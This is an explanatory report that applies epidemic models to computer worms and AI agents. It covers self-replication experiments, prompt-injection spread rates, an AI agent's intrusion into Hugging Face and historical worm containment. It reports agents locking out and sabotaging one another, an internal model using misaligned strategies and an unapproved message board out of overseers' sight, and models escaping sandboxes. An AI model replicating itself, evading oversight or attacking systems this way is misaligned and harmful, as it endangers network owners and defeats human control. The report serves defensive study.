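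However, the planted weaknesses meant that every machine on the network had at least one known flaw, so the results don't show how often the worm would get into a well-patched machine. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would have a mix of vulnerable and sound machines, and that they did not test the worm's ability to find the vulnerable ones. Their network was also flat, meaning any machine could contact any other, which they regard as the worst case.

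Suppose only one machine in ten has a weakness the worm can use, and the worm spends as long on each of the others as on a vulnerable one. Under the random-scanning formula, the transmission rate would fall to a tenth, and the doubling time would rise from one day to ten. Patching would therefore still slow or stop the worm, but administrators would have to fix many different weaknesses instead of one.

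### The rise from 6% to 81%

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had earlier tested the steps a model would need to copy itself separately, and models could not yet do all of them. Palisade Research, a laboratory that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. An agent had to break into another machine, obtain credentials there and set up a working AI model with a copy of the agent's own program and instructions.

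The best-known result is a rise in the success rate from 6% to 81% within a year. Both figures are for Anthropic's models, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Both of these models installed Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than copies of themselves, so any further spread depended on how well Qwen could break into the next machine and install itself there.

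Qwen did worse. A version with 122 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) copied itself in 6 to 19% of attempts, depending on the type of weakness, and a newer version with 27 billion parameters did so in 33%. If each copy of the newer version made only one attempt, R would be 0.33 and the chain would soon die out, but four attempts on different machines would raise R to 1.3, enough for sustained spread. The 81% applies only to the first step of such a chain.

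Some chains did continue for several steps. In one run, the newer version of Qwen moved between virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, according to Live in the Future.

The researchers told the agents to replicate, named the machines to attack and approved every command automatically. The targets had weak defences and hardware that could run the model. According to The Decoder, the experiment tested whether models can replicate, not whether they tend to.

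Palisade Research also published a simulator that extends these results to an unlimited supply of targets. It projects that an attack starting with Opus 4.6 would produce 13,000 copies within 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulation seems to treat every copy as equal to Opus in capability, although the experiment installed copies of Qwen. Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

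### Small models on household devices

Few of the machines a worm might reach have a data-centre GPU. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study for Anthropic, examined whether smaller models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices instead. Zhou and Freeman tested several parts of the process separately, and no small model completed all of it.

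The researchers first showed that such devices can run a useful model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a Google model with 26 billion parameters among them, because no single box had enough memory. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that rate, a reply of 500 tokens takes more than 20 minutes. The researchers had set up the boxes themselves, so this experiment did not test replication.

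In a second test, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. Ordinary malware has to be written for each type in advance.

The closest thing to a worm was a test on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Zhou and Freeman planted an agent on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and start a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. As in Palisade's tests, the stronger model installed a weaker one, in this case with 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 itself is much too large to run on a TV box.

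Smaller models could carry out individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They improved when earlier copies left notes for later ones. In the set-up task, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If a worm passes on such notes, its transmission rate b could increase as it spreads.

Zhou and Freeman project that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small self-replicating models may be possible soon after. They expect such a worm to double in size every few days. At three days per doubling, it would take about two months to grow from one device to two million, roughly the peak size of an existing botnet the study uses for comparison. The worm would spread slowly but be hard to shut down, because it would have no central system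 to switch off and owners rarely clean or update such devices.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The last objection is the most serious for estimating how fast a real worm would spread, since getting in is usually the hard part. The researchers also say that the missing login makes their results an upper bound, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

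The objection that the model was told to spread is a good reason not to treat the study as evidence that a model would start spreading on its own initiative. It matters less for criminal use, because a criminal who released a worm would also tell it to spread. Experts told Live Science that criminals using AI agents worry them more than models escaping by themselves. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems.

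The projection is less certain than the measurements because it depends on past progress continuing. Even if small models match GLM-5.2 on schedule, they will have done so on a test without logins. The study also applies only indirectly to developers' machines, which have more memory than a TV box but are usually better protected.

### Self-replicating programs without an attacker

In all these experiments, somebody told the agents to attack. But in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents began attacking one another while doing ordinary programming work. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

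Three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had to rewrite a program on a fourth machine in a different programming language. The researchers gave each copy a different target language and did not tell it about the other two copies. The agents had four hours per run, and the researchers did 120 runs for each model.

Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents locked one another out of the shared machine, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised some of their programs as another agent's. Anthropic describes the result as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. In its examples, agents fought over one machine they had all been told to work on, so these programs were not worms in the sense used here.

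The agents were not compromised either, because no outsider had altered their instructions, settings or software. They were trying to finish their assigned work, so a defence that only looks for malicious instructions from outside would have found nothing to block.

The conflicts ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5. The agents typically explained their conflicting instructions, removed the harmful programs and asked for a human to decide. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent forced the others out or the conflict did not end. More capable models weren't always gentler, and agents running the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

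Other tests in the same study suggest that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. In one test, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their version of a project. If agents react this similarly to malicious text, an attack that works on one will probably work on most others using the same model. Anthropic expects more variety in practice because real agents have different tasks and come from different companies.

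### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an AI agent got into the company's internal systems through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processed uploads. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of connected computers) over a weekend.

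So the agent used credentials to move between machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's later account, reports that once inside, the agent moved by posing as a legitimate user or system, not by exploiting further software flaws. The Morris worm and the npm worms also logged in as legitimate users.

The company's account, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, says a combination of OpenAI models drove the agent. It reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and says the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. The agent worked from many short-lived sandboxes, which evidently did not confine it.

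The intrusion does not appear to have been a worm. Both of Hugging Face's accounts describe a campaign directed from outside, in which the agent moved from one internal system to the next, and neither describes the machines it entered as running new copies that infected others. The agent had access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software packages were clean. If the agent had altered those packages, the compromise could have reached the company's users.

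Hugging Face closed the original way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed the response.

The defenders also used AI. An AI system that sorts security alerts had flagged the intrusion, and other models analyzed the agent's log in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, running on its own computers. The same open-weight model later completed Anthropic's replication test.

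## What the cases share and what an epidemic model can say about agents

The table compares the main outbreaks, attacks and experiments described so far. A second generation means that a victim's machine, account or agent infected another without the attacker stepping in.

| Case | Route | Known reach | Speed | Human action needed | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Software flaws, guessed passwords, trust lists | 1,000 to 6,000 machines | Rate unknown | None | Yes |
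| Code Red, July 2001 | Web server flaw | At least 359,000 machines | Doubled in 23 minutes | None | Yes |
| Slammer, 2003 | Database flaw | At least 75,000 machines | Doubled in 6 to 10 seconds | None | Yes |
| Witty, 2004 | Flaw in security software | About 12,000 machines | Doubled in about 4 minutes (calculated) | None | Yes |
| First Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Stolen npm credentials | 180 to 500 packages; machines unknown | Unknown | Installing a package | Yes |
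| Second wave, November 2025 | Stolen npm credentials | 796 packages; machines unknown | Unknown | Installing a package | Yes |
| Cline, February 2026 | One stolen npm credential | About 4,000 downloads; machines unknown | No onward spread | Installing Cline | None observed |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Lookalike npm packages | 19 packages; machines unknown | Unknown | Installing a package | None observed |
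| CanisterSprawl and Mini Shai-Hulud, spring 2026 | Stolen credentials | 22 and over 170 packages; machines unknown | Unknown | Installing a package | Reported, links unknown |
| Miasma, June 2026 | Stolen credentials, altered project settings | 32 packages, 123 repositories; machines unknown | Unknown | Installing a package or opening a project | Reported, links unknown |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Malicious dataset, then stolen credentials | Several clusters in one company; machines unknown | Two and a half days inside | None reported | None reported |
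| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Stolen npm credentials | 444 packages; machines unknown | Eight namespaces in an hour | Installing a package | Yes |
| testmetest, July to October 2026 | Altered project settings | 42 repositories, 11 owners; machines unknown | Unknown | Opening a project | Unknown |
| AgentWorm (laboratory) | Web pages, skills, chat messages | Chains of up to five handoffs | Unknown in hours | None | Yes |
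| Share-Borne AI Virus (laboratory) | Shared documents | 60 to 100% of 30 assistants | One infection per two time steps | Sharing documents (simulated) | Yes |
| Adaptive worm (laboratory) | Planted flaws and default passwords | 20 of 33 machines | Doubled in about a day | None | Yes, up to seven generations |
| Palisade's test (laboratory) | Planted weaknesses | A few virtual machines | Unknown | None | Yes, in some runs |
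| Household devices (laboratory) | Devices without logins | Up to eight simulated devices | Unknown | None | Unknown |

The cases were counted in units too different to rank them by size. In 2001 and 2003, researchers counted infected machines by watching for the worms' random probes. But a worm that logs in to npm as a publisher contacts only ordinary services, so the evidence of its spread is in the registry's logs and on the victims' computers.

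Every confirmed second generation outside a laboratory came through a software flaw or a valid login. The cases in which an AI agent passed on the infection were all experiments, where researchers supplied the first infection and chose the targets.

The need for human action slowed the newer worms less than one might expect. A poisoned package has to be installed, but build servers install packages all day with nobody watching. ChainDrop's first release from another publisher came three minutes after keyv's.

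### What uneven networks change

According to the survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), Kephart and White's 1991 network model used a directed random graph, in which one-way links join points at random. One-way links suit software packages because a package's author can infect the people who install it, but those people can't infect the author the same way.

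White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, compared such models with six years of records from several hundred thousand PCs. In the models, a virus above the epidemic threshold may grow roughly linearly instead of exponentially if people share software mostly with those near them. Growth was also slow in the records, where viruses took months or years to become widespread, and fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses had appeared in a real incident. Many of the others were probably below the threshold, according to *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993).

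In 2001 the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani obtained a more worrying result in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* by modelling a network in which some machines have far more contacts than others. They wanted to explain why computer viruses survived for so long while infecting so few machines. In records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, typical lifetimes ranged from about 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software could usually remove a new virus within days or weeks of the first report. With equal mixing, viruses could persist at such a low level only if every one of them were just above the threshold, which is very unlikely.

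Their explanation was that the viruses spread over a scale-free network, in which most machines have few contacts and a few hubs have a great many. A hub is more likely than other machines to catch an infection and also passes it to more of them. Using k for a machine's number of contacts and b for the infection rate per contact, their equations imply

R = (b/g) × (average of k²) / (average of k)

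If all machines have the same number of contacts, this reduces to k·b/g, the formula given earlier. Now suppose that 990 machines have 2 contacts each, 10 hubs have 200 each, and b/g is 0.05. The full formula gives an R of about 5, because half of all contacts lead to a hub. Using only the average of about 4 contacts per machine would give an R of 0.2, which would suggest that the outbreak ends quickly.

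In a scale-free network, the average of k² grows without limit as the network gets larger, so the threshold disappears. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that even a weakly infectious virus persists, though at a very low level. In their network, with an average of 6 contacts and b/g of 0.1, about 7% of machines stay infected. If all machines had exactly 6 contacts, R would be 0.6 and the virus would die out. Halving b/g to 0.05 reduces the infected share in the scale-free network to about 0.25%.

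This result depends on some hubs being extremely large. A longer paper by the same two physicists, *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, shows that the threshold returns if very large hubs are rare enough. Any real network is finite, so its threshold may be low but isn't zero. eWeek's *Under the Microscope* reports another objection, from a researcher named Lloyd, that a machine in the model can catch the same virus again after it has been cleaned. Whether a developer can be compromised again in the same way depends on whether they change how they publish after a theft.

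The direction of the links matters more for npm. In the physicists' network, a machine with many contacts is both highly exposed and highly infectious. The maintainer of a popular package can infect many people but doesn't necessarily install more packages than anyone else. If a machine's exposure is unrelated to how many others it can infect, R is the average number of infections a machine causes, which is again 0.2 in the example. Hubs can then sustain an outbreak despite the low average only if popular publishers are also more likely to be infected, which could be true if they run many automated builds, for example.

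An attacker can also start at a hub, as ChainDrop's attacker did with keyv. Even when the average correctly predicts whether an outbreak can grow, a worm's early survival depends on whether it reaches one of the few developers whose packages or accounts are widely trusted.

### An illustration from the Cline figures

The Cline release didn't spread from its victims, but its download figures show how much the time to removal could matter if a similar release did. It was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours, or about 500 times an hour. Suppose one in 1,000 downloading machines held a publishing credential for another package with the same reach. R would then be the number of machines that ran the code before the release was withdrawn, divided by 1,000.

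| Release withdrawn after | Downloads | R | Share of machines with a credential needed for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4,000 | 4 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 2 hours | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 14 minutes | 117 | about 0.1 | 1 in 117 |

The bad version of Cline was the newest for about eight hours, and StepSecurity took 14 minutes to flag it. In the eight-hour case, the number of compromised accounts would at first double about every 1.4 hours if the worm used each credential immediately. In the 14-minute case, nine in ten compromised accounts would infect no others.

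The share of one in 1,000 is an assumption, but the second npm wave of 2025 offers a rough comparison. It used at least eight publishing accounts, and Wiz recovered about 12,000 distinct files describing infected systems, or one account for every 1,500 files. That ratio suggests that one in 1,000 isn't absurd, but it doesn't measure the share, because eight is a minimum, the files may cover only some of the victims, and the attacker may have obtained some of the accounts in another way.

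Measuring the share properly would take three kinds of data from a real outbreak:

- the number of separate machines that ran the malicious code, for each poisoned release
- the number of those machines that held a working publishing credential for an account not yet compromised
- the number of machines that each of those accounts could reach through its own packages

npm's logs could supply much of this if investigators matched the login behind each poisoned release to the machine that lost it.

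The download count also overstates the number of machines, because mirrors and build servers fetch the same file repeatedly. If the 4,000 downloads came from 1,000 machines, R in the eight-hour case would be 1 instead of 4.

The assumption of equal reach is probably also too pessimistic, because an attacker is likely to start with an unusually popular package. If the victims' packages have a tenth of Cline's reach, the first release still compromises four new accounts in eight hours, but each of those leads to only 0.4 more on average. The outbreak ends after about seven new accounts in all. Observers who saw one account infect four others within a day could easily conclude that R was 4. ChainDrop's slow growth after its first hour would fit this pattern, though npm's removals would also explain it.

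### Applying the model to groups of agents

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent proposed an epidemic model in which one agent passes a harmful plan to another as text. Each agent session in the model is susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. An exposed session has received the plan but hasn't yet continued it. A session recovers when the agent corrects itself or someone isolates or resets the session, but recovery brings no lasting immunity.

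Their model doesn't need an attacker. An agent on an ordinary task may come up with a harmful shortcut by itself, which they call accidental mutation. If the chance of this is p per decision and a group of agents makes M independent decisions, the chance of at least one such start is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of misbehaving at each decision, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in 100,000 decisions is 63%. A model that almost never misbehaves could therefore still start outbreaks if enough copies run for long enough. Making it misbehave less often would make outbreaks rarer but wouldn't lower R, which depends on how agents treat what they receive from others.

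When a population has several kinds of agent, the researchers calculate R from a table showing how many sessions of each kind an infected session of a given kind infects. R is the table's spectral radius, a quantity that also describes irregular networks of machines.

Reports about OpenAI's agents, including reports of the Hugging Face intrusion, prompted the work. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI-safety organisations, into a message board that the agents had used without permission. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks.

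It isn't clear how so many agents found the same board. They might have told one another through an unnoticed channel, received the same inputs, or discovered it independently. Only the first would make this an epidemic with successive generations of cases. Shared inputs would make it a common-source outbreak. Wu and colleagues treated the unnoticed channel as a hypothesis and looked for similar channels in public systems.

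They examined 14 set-ups that people use to test agents on many tasks at once. Besides the network shared by containers in mini-SWE-agent, they found a scoring system in which one attempt could overwrite files from another. Some web-browsing tests used shared application accounts, so one session might leave text for the next. Other set-ups turned networking off or gave every trial fresh data. Whether agents can infect each other depends partly on configuration choices unrelated to the AI model.

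The table shows each model's results in the test of harmful plans. The last column shows the results when the agent received unfinished harmful work and was told to continue.

| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm when asked directly | Harm when continuing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

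The two GLM models usually refused the direct request but were much more likely to carry out the same action when it looked like work in progress. In a slightly different test of a service that claimed to offer GPT-5.5, the rate of carrying out the action rose from 21% to 53%.

Wu and colleagues then cut the unfinished work short at various points for two of the models. The GLM model caused harm in 6 of 22 runs where the fragment still contained a complete tool command, and in none of the 38 where it didn't. The DeepSeek model's harm rate was 85% with the uncut text and zero with every partial fragment. It also completed none of the tasks safely with those fragments, so the zero rate isn't evidence that it recognised the danger. These runs suggest that a ready-made action spreads more easily than a description of a plan, but the cuts also changed how much text the agent received.

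Each task ran only once per condition, so the individual percentages are rough. Zero harmful actions in 20 ordinary tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses a simpler formula, R = k × p, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader obeys it and passes it on. The paper takes p from published prompt-injection tests. In one of these, the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, obeyed 10.7% of attacks. With 10 readers per message, R is 1.07, and an outbreak that starts from one agent has a 14% chance of continuing indefinitely. With 20 readers, the chance is 85%. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 29.6% of attacks, so four readers are enough to push R above 1.

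These figures are upper estimates, as Wang and Saxena acknowledge, because an agent that obeys a malicious text doesn't always repeat it. The formula also treats every reader as a new, independent target, which is accurate only early in an outbreak. In the document experiment with 30 assistants, limited contact with infected documents kept R at about 2 or less.

But the formula does show why a more resistant model may not be enough. If developers make agents ten times as resistant but connect each one to ten times as many others, R stays the same. Wang and Saxena add that p is likely to vary little among agents built on the same model.

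### GovAI's estimate for destructive worms

None of these models says how much damage a worm would do. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimate the economic cost of worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. They argue that the main obstacle to building one is what they call an elite exploit, a way of using software flaws that meets four conditions:

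- it works without any action by the victim
- it lets the attacker run any code remotely
- it gives the attacker an administrator's permissions or more
- it works on more than 10 million systems

Halstead and Righetti's main evidence comes from two worms of 2017. That April, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of these, EternalBlue, had taken NSA analysts nearly a year to develop, and about 400 million Windows systems were vulnerable before Microsoft released a patch. Within about two months, North Korea had used it in a worm called WannaCry and Russia in one called NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. They think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion, since an accidental off switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours and Russia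 had designed NotPetya to limit the damage to Ukraine.

In the dataset Halstead and Righetti use, these are the only major worms since 2009, and both came soon after the leak, which supports the idea of a bottleneck. But the leaked tools were available to everyone, and only states used them for worms this destructive. WannaCry's code also contained many mistakes. They conclude that the remaining steps take real skill too, though probably much less than developing the exploit.

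To estimate the risk, they divide attackers into five classes by resources. For each class, they multiply the chance that it could build such a worm within a year by the chance that it would want to release one. Calling that product pᵢ for class i, the expected yearly damage from a first major attack is

[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

An attack that has a 20% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion a year. The next question is how that figure would change if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit alone in three months.

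Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 forecasters with strong records answered the same question in mid-2025. Around the turn of the year, 17 people answered, only 4 of them experts. Under the AI scenario, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. In the separate calculation by attacker class, the increase from a first attack is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

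Halstead and Righetti present these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. The sample was small and drawn from people who were easy to recruit. Before answering, respondents had also read a 16-page version of the report without its estimates, so their agreement that exploits are the bottleneck isn't fully independent evidence. Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figure in the class-by-class calculation themselves.

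In the survey, the median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both answers predate Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model much better at developing exploits than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. They don't think AI has reached that level, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public when they wrote. However, they can't rule out that an unrestricted, downloadable model as capable as Mythos would reach it.

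### Whether stolen credentials avoid the bottleneck

The npm worms spread through install scripts and valid logins, so they needed no elite exploit. A model developer that tested only for elite exploits could therefore miss this route. The worms fall outside the GovAI definition, which excludes attacks that need a victim to do something and worms that mainly steal data.

NotPetya shows that a destructive worm can spread partly through stolen credentials. The attackers first compromised M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, so many victims received the worm through software they trusted. Inside a company, it used the NSA's exploits against unpatched machines and stolen passwords against patched ones. Halstead and Righetti don't separate the damage by route, so it isn't clear how destructive NotPetya would have been with passwords alone.

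The best reply to this argument is that a worm can spread widely without being very destructive. EternalBlue gave a worm the highest level of control over Windows, including access to backups, on hundreds of millions of machines. A poisoned package normally runs with one developer's permissions, and only where somebody installs it. The npm worms show that stolen credentials can carry code to many publishers in a few hours, but not that such code could destroy data on the scale of NotPetya.

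The gap may be narrower than this suggests, since destructive code is cheap. Halstead and Righetti report that programs for wiping or encrypting files sell for about $1,000, and SANDWORM_MODE already contained an inactive function for wiping files. Developers' machines can also hold credentials for cloud systems that are worth far more than the files on the disk. If a worm poisoned a program that ordinary companies install, as Russia did with M.E.Doc, it could reach well beyond developers.

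However, a destructive worm would be noticed sooner. Wiping a machine alerts its owner and removes a computer the worm could have spread from, so in the epidemic models it raises the removal rate g and lowers R. An attacker could avoid this by destroying nothing until the worm had finished spreading, but a longer wait would give security companies more time to find it.

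## Which containment measures worked

Defenders can slow a worm in three ways. They can lower its transmission rate b, so that each infected machine infects others less often. They can raise the removal rate g by cleaning or disconnecting infected machines sooner. Or they can reduce the share of susceptible machines, for example by patching them before the worm arrives. If a share s is susceptible at the start, R is s·b/g, so halving s, halving b or doubling g would each halve R.

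In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues call these containment, treatment and prevention. They expected prevention to fall short because software would always have flaws, and considered treatment too slow because writing and testing a patch takes days. Containment looked more promising because defenders only have to recognise the worm, which is easier than repairing the flaw it uses. They then calculated how well containment would have to work.

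### How quickly defenders have to react

The researchers simulated a worm modelled on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses and 10 probes a second from each infected machine. They defined reaction time as the delay between a machine's infection and when all the others could act on it. A defence counted as completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours in 95% of runs. The researchers avoided averages because a worm that happens to find vulnerable machines early spreads much faster. With no defence, the worm infected 55% of vulnerable machines in four hours on average, but defenders who wanted 95% confidence had to plan for 80%.

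The simulations compared two strategies. With address blocking, machines ignore all traffic from machines on a list of infected ones. With content filtering, they discard any message that contains a known piece of the worm's code. Address blocking worked only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, while content filtering still worked with a reaction time of almost two hours.

The 20-minute limit on reaction time is the point where R, the average number of machines each infected machine infects, equals 1. Every newly infected machine has a new address, so it can spread the worm until the others block it. R is therefore b, the rate at which one machine infects others, multiplied by the reaction time. The simulated worm had a b of about 3 per hour, or one new infection every 20 minutes. The real Code Red was slower, and at its fitted rate the limit would have been 33 to 38 minutes. A content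 filter stops every copy once defenders have identified the code. The worm spreads freely until then, but an outbreak that starts from one machine reaches only about 400 in two hours on average.

Defenders have much less time to stop faster worms. To prevent a worm that sends 100 probes a second from infecting more than 10% of machines, they would have to react within 3 minutes if they blocked it by address, or 18 minutes if they blocked it by content. The same formula as above gives about 14 seconds for blocking Slammer by address.

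Filtering by content can lose its advantage over blocking by address if a worm changes its code in every copy, because each copy may then need its own filter. SANDWORM_MODE included a feature that used an AI model to vary its code in this way, although the feature was switched off in the packages that researchers found. Text that manipulates agents is even easier to vary than code.

### Where to put the filter

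Those deadlines assume that everyone takes part. Moore and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation, using 338,652 machines that Code Red had infected and the 6,378 networks they had belonged to. Only some networks had a content filter, which took two hours to react. When 75% of customer networks filtered their own traffic, the worm still infected over 25% of vulnerable machines within a day. When the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered all traffic passing through them, it infected under 5%.

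The large providers did better because they carry other networks' traffic. The top ten were on 88% of the paths between vulnerable machines. But even the top 100 could not contain a worm that sent 100 probes a second. The worm infected at least 18% of machines however quickly the providers reacted, because about 1% of the paths did not pass through their filters.

A package registry such as npm is better placed to contain a worm than any of these providers, because nearly every installation of an npm package comes from the registry or a copy of it. But npm can't filter a worm's spread through project files on GitHub, a route Miasma also used.

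### Slowing down new connections

In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson proposed limiting how quickly a computer can connect to new machines, which works without recognising the worm. An infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, whereas ordinary users mostly return to the same few. Twycross and Williamson implemented the idea as a program in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003). The program immediately allows connections to the last five machines the computer contacted. It queues connections to any other machine and releases one a second. If the queue reaches 100, the program blocks all further connections.

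The throttle stopped the Nimda worm on a single machine in a quarter of a second, after letting one connection through. On a test network of 16 machines without throttles, Nimda infected every machine in about 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With throttles on three quarters, it infected about half of the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it could not spread.

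Wide adoption matters so much because the throttle limits only outgoing connections, which protects other people's machines but not the one it is installed on. As adoption rose, the worm's traffic fell sooner than its infections did. Traffic dropped by more than half when half of the machines had throttles, which would have helped against congestion like Slammer's. The throttle seems to have inconvenienced users little, since nobody reported slower connections in preliminary trials.

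A worm that spreads slowly enough could stay below the limit. Moore and colleagues estimate that putting Williamson's original throttle on every machine would slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but its growth would still be exponential. If their simulated worm could contact only one new machine a second, the number of infected machines would double every 2.3 hours instead of every 14 minutes.

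Such a throttle would hardly slow the npm worms, since they contact only a few ordinary services. Their publishing is much more unusual. ChainDrop, for example, released 2,212 versions in under four hours. A registry could queue releases from an account that suddenly publishes far more than usual, and ask the maintainer to confirm them. Applying this to every account would avoid partial adoption, but organisations that release dozens of packages together would sometimes have to wait.

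### Conficker and the seized domains

The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about four weeks earlier, and it infected millions of computers. Every day, infected machines generated the same list of 250 domain names and checked them for new instructions, so the attacker had to register only one. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, so they could register or block all the names first.

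*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, describes the effort. In February 2009, Microsoft, ICANN, security companies and the operators of domain registries formed what became the Conficker Working Group. Later that month the attacker released a version that would choose from 50,000 names a day in 110 domains, such as .com and national ones. Some national registries would not block names without a court order, and the attacker might need only one name that was missed. Piscitello concludes that blocking names this way doesn't scale.

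The group still blocked most of the names. *Conficker Working Group* (Rendon Group, 2011), a report based on interviews with 15 members, says they considered keeping the attacker from controlling the machines their biggest success. The success was incomplete because the attacker had updated nearly a million computers to the new version. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that this version later installed a program selling fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought.

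The group's members said their biggest failure was in cleaning up infected machines. Blocking the domains limited what the attacker could do, but machines stayed infected and the worm could spread without instructions. According to Asghari and colleagues, infections in the 62 countries they studied typically peaked around the end of 2010, well over a year after the group started. They then fell by a median of 37% a year, a rate that takes a year and a half to halve infections. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected.

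Several countries had set up national centres to notify infected users and help them clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found that these centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker infections fell. In many countries the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so infected users were evidently less likely than others to replace their computers. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their machines.

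Cutting a compromised agent off from its attacker would have the same limits if the agent could infect others by itself. It would work better against a worm like the Share-Borne AI Virus, whose main version needed an outside service to restore its text.

### WannaCry's accidental off switch

Registering a single domain stopped WannaCry from spreading, although Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who registered it, didn't know that it would. He describes what happened in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). On 12 May 2017 he ran a sample of the worm and saw it look up an unregistered domain. He registered the domain to count infected machines, as he had done with thousands of others. The worm's code stopped running whenever the domain answered. Hutchins thinks this check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis, because some test environments answer for every domain,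 including those that don't exist.

The domain worked on every copy that could reach it, without help from the machines' owners. In the epidemic model, it reduced b to almost zero for everyone at once. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) shows how much this mattered to the health service in England, where the worm locked 34 hospital trusts out of devices. Of these, 29 were in two regions that NHS England believes the worm reached before Hutchins registered the domain. In the following four months, officials found another 92 organisations whose systems were contacting the domain but had not been locked out. Some were probably doing this for their own security work, but others may have caught the worm after the domain was registered.

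The switch did not repair machines whose files the worm had already encrypted, as DW's *Spread of global cyberattack curbed* (2017) pointed out. It also worked only on that version of the worm. Two days later a variant with a different domain appeared, and *WannaCry new variants detected* (2017) describes how another researcher stopped it by registering that domain too. An attacker could have removed the check altogether, so MalwareTech urged everyone to patch. Every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

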